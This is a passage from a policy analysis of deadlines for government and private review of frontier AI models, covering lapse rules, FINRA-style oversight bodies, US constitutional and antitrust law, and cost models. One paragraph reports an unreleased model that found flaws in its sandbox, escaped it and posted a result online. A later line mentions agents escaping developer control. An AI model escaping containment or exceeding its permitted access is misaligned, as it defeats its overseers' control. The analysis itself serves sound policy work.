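If a developer may release its model once a deadline has passed, the industry can weaken testing without influencing any results, by keeping the reviewer too small to finish on time. In the earlier example of 40 reviews a year under a 60-day limit, cutting the number of teams from five to four roughly doubles the number of unfinished reviews, from about 7 to 15. A team of ten engineers would cost about $10 million a year at Thomas's estimate of their pay, a small sum for a frontier developer. The body could refuse to hire another team for the respectable reason that its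 existing five were idle a third of the time.

If an industry-funded body weakened its testing by spending less, that would be difficult to distinguish from ordinary thrift. FINRA cut its staff by about 500 in 2025 and has returned surplus fees to its members, and neither decision proves that it became less rigorous. A minimum levy would prevent the companies from underfunding an AI body, but would not ensure that it spent the money on testers. Congress could require the body to spend any surplus on testing before returning anything, and to publish how many reviews it had failed to finish.

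The lapse rule also changes how much funding companies want the reviewer to have. If a late review delays the release, every developer in the queue has a reason to pay for more testers, as drug companies did when their fees began to fund more FDA reviewers in 1992. But if a model can be released once the deadline passes, a developer that expects a bad result benefits if the reviewer is understaffed. Companies that expect a good result lose little from the understaffing, so they have less reason to object.

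If developers had to wait for review, they might also press an overworked reviewer to pass models quickly, and a company that already had a strong model on sale might welcome a queue that delayed its rivals. A government-funded reviewer could be understaffed too, since developers could lobby Congress for a small CAISI just as they could vote for a small SRO.

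## Which limits does US law set on private review and on approval by silence?

Congress can let a private body test AI models, but a government agency has to keep the final say when the body uses public power over a developer. This limit mainly puts refusals at legal risk, because a private reviewer that lets a model through by missing its deadline has not forced anyone to do anything. If releasing a model counts as speech, which is disputed, the Constitution may even require a short deadline. Without a statute, antitrust law restricts what developers may agree among themselves about release dates.

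### How much control the agency must keep

The Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress and executive power to the president. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may use such power only if it "functions subordinately" to an agency that supervises it. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a private company that helps the FCC calculate how much telephone companies must pay into a fund for affordable service. The Court upheld the arrangement because the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its figures, and because the company makes no policy.

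Under the FCC's rules, the payment rate counts as approved if the FCC does not act within 14 days. The Court therefore upheld a scheme in which an agency can adopt a private body's work by staying silent. This gives some support to deemed approval of an SRO's rules, but the support is limited because the FCC's company does arithmetic, whereas a rule on how much a model may help with a cyberattack is a policy choice. Thomas takes the cautious view that no SRO rule should take effect without the supervisor's approval.

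Litigation over horse racing has tested how closely a federal agency must supervise a private regulator. In 2020 Congress recognised a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the rulemaking scheme in 2022 because the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute, even if it disagreed with the policy. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC told them that it could not question the authority's choice.

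Congress then gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the authority's rules, as the SEC can with FINRA's. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended scheme accept this arrangement for rules, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), but they disagree about enforcement.

The Fifth Circuit's latest opinion in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (Duncan, 2026) holds the enforcement scheme unconstitutional. The authority can investigate, search, fine and sue without asking the FTC. The FTC can overturn a fine later, but by then the owner has been through the search and the hearing, and the fine applies during the appeal unless someone suspends it. Duncan compares this to a city that lets car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers and has the police review the fines afterwards, where most people would say the enthusiasts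 were enforcing the law.

The Sixth Circuit upheld the same scheme in December 2025. It relied on the FTC's power to review each penalty afresh and to issue rules limiting the authority's searches and subpoenas. Duncan replies that the statute gives the search and subpoena powers to the authority, and that an agency's rule cannot change a statute.

The disagreement may not last. Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket* reports that the Supreme Court suspended an earlier version of the Fifth Circuit's ruling in October 2024. In 2025 the Court told the appeals courts to reconsider their decisions. The Fifth Circuit has put its June 2026 ruling on hold. The docket of *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026) shows that Oklahoma and other states petitioned the Supreme Court in May to review the Sixth Circuit's decision, and that the racing authority responded on 28 August.

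An AI body modelled on FINRA would have a better chance in the Fifth Circuit than the racing authority did. Duncan notes that the SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, take enforcement away from FINRA and remove its directors for cause, though he expresses no opinion on whether FINRA is constitutional. The supervisor in Thomas's proposal could also enforce rules directly, but it could not remove the SRO's directors. Thomas includes direct enforcement partly because he expects courts to reject exclusive enforcement by the SRO.

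### A refusal while the supervisor is silent

Suppose an SRO refuses to approve a model on 31 March, the developer appeals to the supervisor the next day, and the supervisor has not replied by 1 July. Whether the developer must keep waiting depends largely on how far courts extend *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*.

That case concerned FINRA's fast-track attempt to expel Alpine, a brokerage firm. The federal appeals court in Washington ordered a limited injunction in November 2024, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* explains that FINRA may not put an expulsion into effect until the SEC has fully reviewed its merits or the time to seek review has run out. FINRA could otherwise continue its case. The ruling was preliminary, and the Supreme Court declined to take Alpine's appeal in 2025.

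According to Notice & Comment, a Yale Journal on Regulation blog, the court singled out expulsion because it forces a firm to close its securities business, which a later SEC decision cannot undo. Refusing to approve one model would usually do less damage, since a large developer could keep selling its others. A start-up with a single product would be much closer to Alpine's position.

FINRA's treatment of new firms suggests that a private reviewer's refusal to approve a model could take effect before the government supervisor reviews it. A firm that FINRA declines to admit can appeal to the SEC, but it cannot trade in the meantime. A model awaiting release is in a similar position because it has no existing customers. An order to withdraw a model already on sale would be more like an expulsion, so a court would be more likely to delay the order until the supervisor had reviewed it. The comparison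 with FINRA is weaker if the supervisor never replies, because a refusal that no official has examined is hard to describe as the government's decision.

Congress could avoid most of the legal risk by treating the SRO's refusal as a recommendation that binds only once the supervisor confirms it. The supervisor would then need enough staff to review every contested refusal promptly, because dangerous models could go on sale while a review was pending.

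Letting competitors judge each other creates another risk. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set terms for others, partly because the producers' interests might conflict. The racing authority survived a similar challenge because its statute bars from its board anyone with a financial interest in the horses it covers. An AI body with seats for developers could not rely on such a ban, so it would at least need to keep a developer's rivals out of decisions on that developer's models.

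### The Washington Legal Foundation's objection

The Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates in favour of free markets, argues that Congress cannot copy FINRA because FINRA is itself unconstitutional. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) bases this argument on the Appointments Clause, under which the president appoints senior federal officers with the Senate's consent, and Congress may let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint junior ones. FINRA's officials examine firms, enforce federal law and write rules, but none of them was appointed in any of these ways. On this view, closer supervision would not make an AI SRO constitutional, because its officials would still be using government power without a valid appointment.

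Thomas published his design a week before Morgan's article and discusses only nondelegation. The strong supervisor he proposes addresses much of the Fifth Circuit's concern but little of Morgan's. Morgan also considers the president's power to remove officers essential, and the president could not remove the members of Thomas's board.

The Fifth Circuit gave a better reply when it rejected an Appointments Clause challenge to the racing authority. It applied a 1995 Supreme Court case about Amtrak, the passenger railway, under which a corporation counts as part of the government if the government created it by special law to pursue public aims and kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The racing authority does not meet this test, because its founders incorporated it in Delaware shortly before Congress passed the act and it chooses its own directors.

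The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* objects that this test lets Congress escape the clause by handing power to a private company. Cato would instead ask what power the directors hold. Duncan accepts that this would be a problem but says the nondelegation doctrine prevents it, because the company must still answer to an agency. The court in *Alpine* did not rule on this point, so Morgan's argument remains open there.

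Under the Fifth Circuit's test, who creates an AI body and who fills its board could decide the case. Thomas suggests that the statute might name the first independent directors, because the usual process for choosing them needs an existing board. This would give challengers an argument that the racing authority's opponents lacked, even though naming directors once is not a permanent power of appointment. The body would be safer if the developers incorporated it before Congress recognised it.

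### Who can challenge an approval that nobody made?

Courts normally review what an agency decided and why, but approval by silence may leave them no decision or reasons to review. This problem came up in 2014, when the operator of New England's electricity grid filed the results of an auction that set payments to power plants. Under the Federal Power Act, a new rate can take effect after 60 days unless the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) stops it. The four commissioners split two to two, so the rates took effect.

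The consumer group Public Citizen challenged the rates in court. In *Public Citizen v. FERC* (2016), the federal appeals court in Washington held that it could not review them because a deadlock was not an agency action and FERC's notice that the rates had taken effect was not an order. Customers had to pay the rates even though a majority of commissioners had not accepted them.

In 2018 Congress changed the law so that FERC's inaction counts as an order accepting the rate if the 60 days pass because the commissioners split two to two or are too few for a quorum. Opponents can ask FERC for a rehearing, and can go to court if another deadlock or the lack of a quorum blocks that too. Each commissioner must write a statement of views, which gives the court some reasons to examine. In 2023 another appeals court used this procedure to review a rate that had taken effect through a deadlock, and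 upheld the rate.

The 2018 amendment does not cover a commission that is late because it has too much work. If Congress copied its wording for AI, nobody could use it to challenge a model that was approved by default because the reviewer had too few testers to meet the deadline. Opponents of the 16 exchange rules that were deemed approved in 2025 would probably have trouble appealing too, because the Exchange Act provides for appeals against the SEC's final orders.

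OpenAI's blueprint and the American AI Security Act only permit release, so an opponent would have no deemed approval to challenge in court. The opponent could instead ask a court to make the agency finish its review. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed, but only if the law requires the agency to act. The model would probably be on sale throughout the case.

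The opponent would also have to show a concrete injury of its own, which is difficult for someone who fears a catastrophe that would affect everyone. A developer waiting for review under a system with no lapse rule could point to its lost sales. The courts would therefore be more useful to a company complaining about delay than to a member of the public objecting that a review was never finished.

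### Does free speech require a deadline?

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had shown a film at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that the censors would have approved it. The Court set conditions for censorship in advance. Within a short, fixed time, the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it. The censor must prove that the law does not protect the film, and the court must decide promptly. In 1971 the Court read a customs law as giving officials 14 days to start a case against imports they considered obscene, and requiring the case to finish within 60 days of starting.

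If these conditions applied to AI models, a rule that let the wait continue after a missed deadline would be hardest to defend. Anthropic's draft bill would meet the conditions best, because only a judge could block a model. The American AI Security Act's 60-day maximum would help it meet them, but the NSA's recommendations would bind the developer without a judge's approval.

The conditions apply only if releasing a model is speech, and the closest case ended without a final ruling on appeal. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program on the internet. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him in 1999, holding that source code could be speech and that the licensing scheme failed *Freedman*, partly because it set no time limit for cases referred to the president. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the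 case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide. Those rules were part of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department used against Fable 5 in 2026.

In 2000 the Sixth Circuit also protected source code as speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read that way, though researchers do learn from studying them. The developer of a hosted model does not publish the weights, so it would have to argue that the model's answers are speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI.

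Even if releasing a model is speech, a reviewer may not need all of *Freedman*'s safeguards. In 2002 the Supreme Court did not require them for permits to hold events in Chicago's parks, because officials did not judge what anyone planned to say. Testing whether an agent can break into a computer mainly concerns what the model does. A developer would have a stronger speech claim against a refusal based on whether the model will explain how to grow a virus, because that test concerns the content of its answers. No court has settled these questions for frontier models. A short deadline with quick access to a judge would still make a licensing law easier to defend.

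### What rivals may agree without an exemption

Suppose five developers agree not to release new models before 1 September, so that all can finish testing. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and this one would stop the companies from competing to release first. Their safety motive would probably not make the agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

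An agreed date can also delay safety improvements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, partly by agreeing on when to install them. The carmakers settled without a trial. AI developers could likewise agree that none would introduce an expensive safeguard before the others.

Companies can cooperate with less antitrust risk if each still decides for itself when to release its models. They can share test methods, warn each other about jailbreaks and use the same outside testers. If they notify the government of a joint research project, a federal statute limits any antitrust damages over the project to the actual loss instead of the usual triple amount. They may also lobby Congress together for a compulsory waiting period.

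A promise by every developer to give outside testers 30 days with each new model would be harder to judge. It would set a minimum delay for all of them, though not a common release date, and they could argue that reliable testing improves their products. The developers could ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would sue, but a favourable answer would not stop a customer or an excluded rival from suing.

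Thomas suggests that, before Congress legislates, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. The agreement would protect them from antitrust liability while they set up an early version of the SRO. The government could then buy only from developers that followed the standards.

A later statute might not protect the SRO from every antitrust claim. In 1963 the Supreme Court let a securities dealer sue the New York Stock Exchange under antitrust law after the exchange cut off his telephone links to its members without a hearing. An AI body that refused a model without giving reasons or hearing the developer could face a similar claim.

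Approval by silence could weaken the protection further. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992), insurers set prices together and filed them with state officials, and the prices took effect unless the officials objected in time. The insurers claimed the immunity that a state can give to private firms it actively supervises. The Supreme Court held that officials had to have actually examined the prices, not just had the power to object. A federally supervised SRO would rely on a different immunity, but if a rule took effect only because the supervisor missed a deadline, a developer whose model was delayed by it could make the same argument. Congress could reduce that risk by expressly exempting such rules from antitrust law.

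## Which deadline rules could keep review both fast and thorough?

A deadline would work best if it started only once the testers had everything they needed, and if a late review led at first to a limited release. Allowing general sale whenever a review ran late could let developers gain from a slow review, while holding back every such model would give the reviewer little reason to hurry. These rules would not make up for a shortage of testers, and hiring more would probably cost less than the delays.

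### The case for letting the developer go ahead

Supporters of permission to proceed can argue that delay does harm, that a reviewer can work faster when it has to, and that most models would pass anyway.

Trump withdrew a draft of his order in May because its 90-day review window might have made American developers less competitive with China, according to CFR's *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*. A Lawfare article accepts that 90 days would be a real disadvantage, because a developer that takes part releases its model later than one that does not. But this difference exists only because the testing is voluntary. If every company selling in the United States had to wait, each would lose fewer customers to rivals, but customers, including security teams hoping to find flaws before attackers do, would still get better models later.

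A reviewer can speed up only some of its work. It can drop its least useful tests and settle ambiguous results sooner, but it cannot hire testers without money or start before the developer supplies the model. OpenAI's proposal would let a developer proceed even if CAISI was late because of staff or hardware shortages it could do little about.

Most models would probably pass, but those still under review on the last day may be more likely to have serious faults. Suppose a reviewer receives 40 models a year, two of which have a serious fault, and finishes 30 on time. Faulty models may take longer because testers have to follow up strange results. If both are among the ten late ones, 20 per cent of the late models have a serious fault, compared with 5 per cent of all 40. The drugs that the FDA reviewed fastest had fewer safety problems later, which fits this pattern.

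A better argument for permission to proceed is that it stops officials from blocking a model for political reasons by never replying. If a developer has to wait for an answer, officials can do this without giving a reason that a court could examine. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, supports compulsory vetting but worries that an administration could use control over releases for purposes other than safety. Khan also sees legitimate value in not putting a single government censor between a company and its release. A right to a quick court decision would also limit officials' power to block a model by not replying, without letting untested models go on sale automatically.

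### The case for holding the model

While the White House was considering its order, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said models with significant security implications should be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe" (quoted in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*). No set of tests can prove a model safe. Sexton, who would keep models that fail review off the market, calls a finding of safety an assessment, "not a scientific fact". A more workable rule would hold a model back until testers had finished a fixed list of tests.

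Holding a release makes most sense where nobody could undo the harm. Khan points out that making a developer pay after a biological attack does not reverse the attack. This argument is strongest for open-weight models, though a day's access to a hosted model might be enough for an attacker.

The remaining tests must also have a reasonable chance of finding the fault, so a reviewer that wants more time should have to say which tests remain and what they might find.

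A model can also cause trouble before its public release. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model working in a sandbox, an environment meant to cut it off from the internet. One of its instructions was to post a result on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding flaws in the sandbox, then used them to get out and post the result. OpenAI paused deployment of the model and developed new safeguards, but delaying the public release would not by itself have prevented the escape. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

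Finally, the reviewer has to finish on time. Sexton notes that agencies such as the FDA can take years to act, and most of the EPA's chemical reviews have run late since Congress began requiring a finding. The developer also needs to know what would allow the model to be released. The Cato Institute complains that officials withheld Fable and delayed GPT-5.6 without anyone knowing what made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. With a published list of tests, the developer would at least know how much work was left.

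### Comparing the costs

A simple model shows when the remaining tests are worth the wait. Let p be the chance that the AI model has a serious fault that those tests would catch, and H the harm if the developer releases it with that fault. Let D be the loss from each day's delay and t the number of days the tests need.

Expected cost of releasing now = p × H

Cost of holding = D × t

With invented figures of $10 billion for H, $5 million for D and 10 days for t, holding costs $50 million. Releasing costs the same on average when p is $50 million ÷ $10 billion, or 0.5 per cent. If p is higher, holding is cheaper.

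A day of testing is worthwhile if it has at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of catching such a fault. The reviewer should therefore start with the tests most likely to find a serious fault, so that any left unfinished at the deadline are the least likely to find one.

Another option is a staged release, which we can assume would cause 5 per cent of the harm of a full release and 60 per cent of the loss from holding the model back.

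| Chance of a serious fault (p) | Release now | Hold for 10 days | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 million | $50 million | $30.5 million |
| 0.5% | $50 million | $50 million | $32.5 million |
| 1% | $100 million | $50 million | $35 million |
| 5% | $500 million | $50 million | $55 million |

At a 1 per cent chance (p), staged release costs $5 million in expected harm and $30 million in delay. It is the cheapest choice when p is between about 0.3 and 4 per cent, provided the small group carries little of the risk. At p = 1 per cent, staged release costs more than holding if that group carries over 20 per cent of the harm.

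Time spent in a queue also raises the cost of holding the model. If the model first waited 27 days, the average with four teams in the earlier queue example, holding it would cost $185 million, and the break-even chance would rise from 0.5 to 1.85 per cent. A shortage of testers therefore makes immediate release look better, even though the model is no safer.

### What the comparison leaves out

Most seriously, the model ignores the difference between harm that people can repair and harm they cannot. It treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 billion as equal to a certain loss of $100 million. A large company could repay $100 million, but nobody can compensate people who have died. If H were $1 trillion, the break-even chance would be 0.005 per cent, or 1 in 20,000. Testers can rarely show that a risk is that small, so a rule for the worst harms should not depend on an exact estimate of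 p.

The harm, H, also depends on what happens after release. If testers continue their work and the developer switches off a faulty hosted model on day 10, H is limited to the harm users did in those ten days. If that harm were $1 billion, the break-even chance would be 5 per cent. For a model with published weights, H would stay at $10 billion because the developer could not switch off copies that others had downloaded.

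Nobody knows p precisely, and using the most likely value can be misleading. Suppose the testers think there is a 90 per cent chance that p is 0.1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it is 10 per cent. The most likely value favours release, but the average is 1.09 per cent, which makes the expected cost of release $109 million. More tests could also show which value is right, and the simple model leaves out the benefit of that information.

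The developer bears much of the losses from delay, while other people may bear most of the harm from release. A developer deciding alone would probably release at a higher p than the public would accept. Delay can also keep people on an older model with weaker safeguards, and D would have to include that danger. The formulas hold p and t fixed, but a lapse rule gives developers and reviewers reasons to change both.

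### How each rule changes behaviour

None of the federal proposals has yet imposed a compulsory deadline on AI testing, so how one would affect behaviour is still a prediction. Suppose a developer expects a 10 per cent chance that a full review will find a fault that takes 60 days to fix. If each day of delay costs $5 million, the expected cost is $30 million. Halving that chance by supplying the model's documents slowly would save the developer an expected $15 million. If the developer has permission to proceed once the deadline passes, replying slowly costs it nothing as long as the clock keeps running while reviewers wait for the documents. If the model can't be released until the tests are finished, three extra days of delay cancel the saving.

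| If the deadline passes | What the developer may do | What the reviewer may do |
|---|---|---|
| The model counts as approved | Send incomplete material, or submit when the reviewer is busiest | Refuse on thin evidence before the deadline |
| The developer may proceed | Stall, then release before the tests are finished | Demand safeguards early, if it has that power |
| The model counts as refused | Submit early and lobby for a quick decision | Let difficult cases expire without giving reasons |
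| The model stays on hold | Submit early, or describe a new model as a minor update | Keep asking for one more test |
| The developer may appeal to the supervisor | Complain as soon as the rules allow | Serve the developers that complain first |

Refusing a model only to avoid missing the deadline can create more work than it saves, because the developer may resubmit the model almost unchanged and add another review to the queue. To discourage such refusals, the law could require each one to cite either a bad test result or a specific test the reviewer could not complete. The reviewer could then publish separate totals for each kind, so that outsiders could see how often it had refused a model for lack of time.

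The pressure on individual reviewers also depends on what happens if the agency misses the deadline. If the model can then be released, a manager may want a clean report before the deadline so that the agency does not seem to have failed. If the model must stay off the market, the developer and its allies may press the manager to end the wait. Publishing which tests were incomplete would help in both cases, because it would make it acceptable for reviewers to say they had not finished.

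Leaving the rule unstated does not avoid these problems. The Brennan Center says it is "anybody's guess" what would happen if the 30 days in Trump's order ran out before the government had finished its review. A cautious developer might therefore wait for weeks while a bolder one released its model.

### Starting the clock and extending it once

The simplest protection against stalling is to start the review period only when the testers have full access. The idea comes from permit rules such as the FCC's for mobile-phone masts. Among the AI proposals, Anthropic's framework (2026) comes closest to this rule, because it requires that the evaluator get enough time and access.

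The law would have to define full access. If it did not require a version of the model without safeguards, a developer could start the clock by submitting only a version that refused every dangerous question. A complete submission might include both versions, the software the model needs to work as an agent, and the developer's own test results. The reviewer could have five working days to list anything missing, and could not add to the list later. If the developer then changed the model, the reviewer would get extra time only for the affected tests.

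Khan suggests giving CAISI a time-limited extension when it is late, instead of letting the model be released automatically. The American AI Security Act already contains one extension, and the SEC can extend its reviews of exchange rules. The reviewer should have to list the unfinished tests and how many days each one needs, or it will probably take the full extension every time. Even with an extension, the law still needs a rule for what happens if the review is unfinished when the extension ends.

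Adding staff works better than allowing more time. In the queue example, four teams leave 37 per cent of reviews unfinished on day 60. Waiting until day 90 would reduce that to about 20 per cent, while adding a fifth team would reduce it to 18 per cent by day 60.

### Escalation and temporary blocks

FINRA's rule for new member firms lets an applicant complain to the board about a late decision. An AI developer could complain to the supervisor, which could order a decision within seven days, allow a limited release or give the testers a fixed number of extra days. This would work well if the reviewer had neglected the case or the developer had withheld something, but not if every team was busy.

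Escalation would also bring the decision closer to politicians. Sexton would limit the danger by making decisions to block or release a model time-bound and, as far as possible, reversible. Anthropic's framework includes a similar option for imminent catastrophic risks. The government could impose a temporary restriction, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Court delays could therefore end the restriction, but this rule would apply only after the government had identified a specific danger. A judge might need longer than the set period to understand the technical evidence, so the law would have to give these cases priority.

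The FRONTIER Act has a different backstop. According to Sexton, a private verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must report it within 72 hours, and the Secretary of Commerce can then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. A power like this would make permission to proceed safer if testers kept working after release, but it could not protect the public from a fault that nobody had found.

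### Different rules for different risks

The lapse rule can vary by model. The FDA's 30-day rule for clinical trials has an exception for patients who cannot consent. An AI law could likewise let most hosted models proceed when the deadline passes, but hold open-weight models and any model that had already shown signs of helping with biological weapons. None of the federal proposals described earlier makes this distinction in its lapse rule.

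The category would have to depend on facts known when the developer submits the model, because the full tests come later. The reviewer could easily establish whether the developer plans to publish the weights. The developer's own danger tests are also useful, but the developer would have a reason to understate the danger if a worse score meant a longer wait. Anthropic's proposed ban on materially misleading statements about required tests would help, provided the reviewer repeated some of those tests. A model with conflicting results could go into the stricter category until the reviewer resolved the conflict.

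Hassabis would separate models more simply, by exempting those that fall below his benchmarks for a frontier model. This would spare start-ups and universities most of the burden, but it would not help the reviewer decide what to do with a frontier model whose review is late.

### Staged release and minor updates

Sexton would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure first access. They could use the model to repair their systems before attackers had it, and testers could learn from problems the defenders reported. The dispute over the limited preview of GPT-5.6 shows the need for public rules on who gets access.

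Staged release works best against misuse by the public. It protects less against an AI agent escaping its developer's control, since that can happen with very few users. It also does not suit open weights, because any recipient could copy them. A developer could, however, offer the model through its own servers before publishing the weights. Limited access should not become a way to avoid finishing the review, so general release would need its own date and its own rule for unfinished tests.

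OpenAI would use thresholds to decide when a new version needs another evaluation. If a model became materially more capable in a dangerous area or its safeguards became materially weaker, Anthropic would require a new public system card, which describes a model's tests and risks. The same criteria could decide which updates get a full review. In the queue example, removing eight minor updates from the 40 yearly reviews would cut the average wait for four teams from 27 days to about eight.

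A change that looks minor may turn out to be significant, as happened with the 737 MAX. A reviewer could run a short set of automated tests on every update and fully review a few chosen at random. Developers would then have less reason to split one large improvement into several small ones. The short tests would use some of the time saved, so waiting times would fall by less.

### Earlier access and fees

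Sexton, like Thomas, wants outside scrutiny throughout a model's development. Early access would let testers set up their software and obtain any security clearances before the review period began. They could also try their tests on an unfinished version to see which were too easy. They would still have to test the final model, because its abilities may have changed and developers often add safeguards late.

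Nguyen and colleagues propose going beyond early testing by certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring. They warn, however, that a body with access to every leading developer's unreleased models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Testing on the developer's own computers would reduce the number of copies to protect, but could let the developer watch the tests. OpenAI's proposal would also let companies share models with other evaluators before or during CAISI's review. CAISI could save time by using those evaluators' results if it could check their methods.

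The most direct way to shorten reviews is to pay for enough testers. Sexton wants CAISI to have at least $100 million a year, and Khan says funding should match the number of evaluations. The money could come from fees, which partly fund the FDA's drug reviews, or from a shared industry fund for evaluators, as Anthropic suggests.

In the queue example, a fifth team's salaries would total about $10 million a year, or $250,000 for each of the 40 models. The team would cut the average wait by about 21 days, saving more than $100 million a model at the hypothetical delay cost of $5 million a day. Computing would add to the team's cost, but the savings would cover the salaries even if delay cost only a hundredth as much.

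Fees should not fall when the reviewer is late. A refund like the EPA's for late chemical reviews could take money from a reviewer that already had too few staff. Congress could instead set an annual charge high enough to fund a minimum number of review teams, and raise it when submissions increased. The charge should pay for more teams than an average month requires, because many releases come close together.
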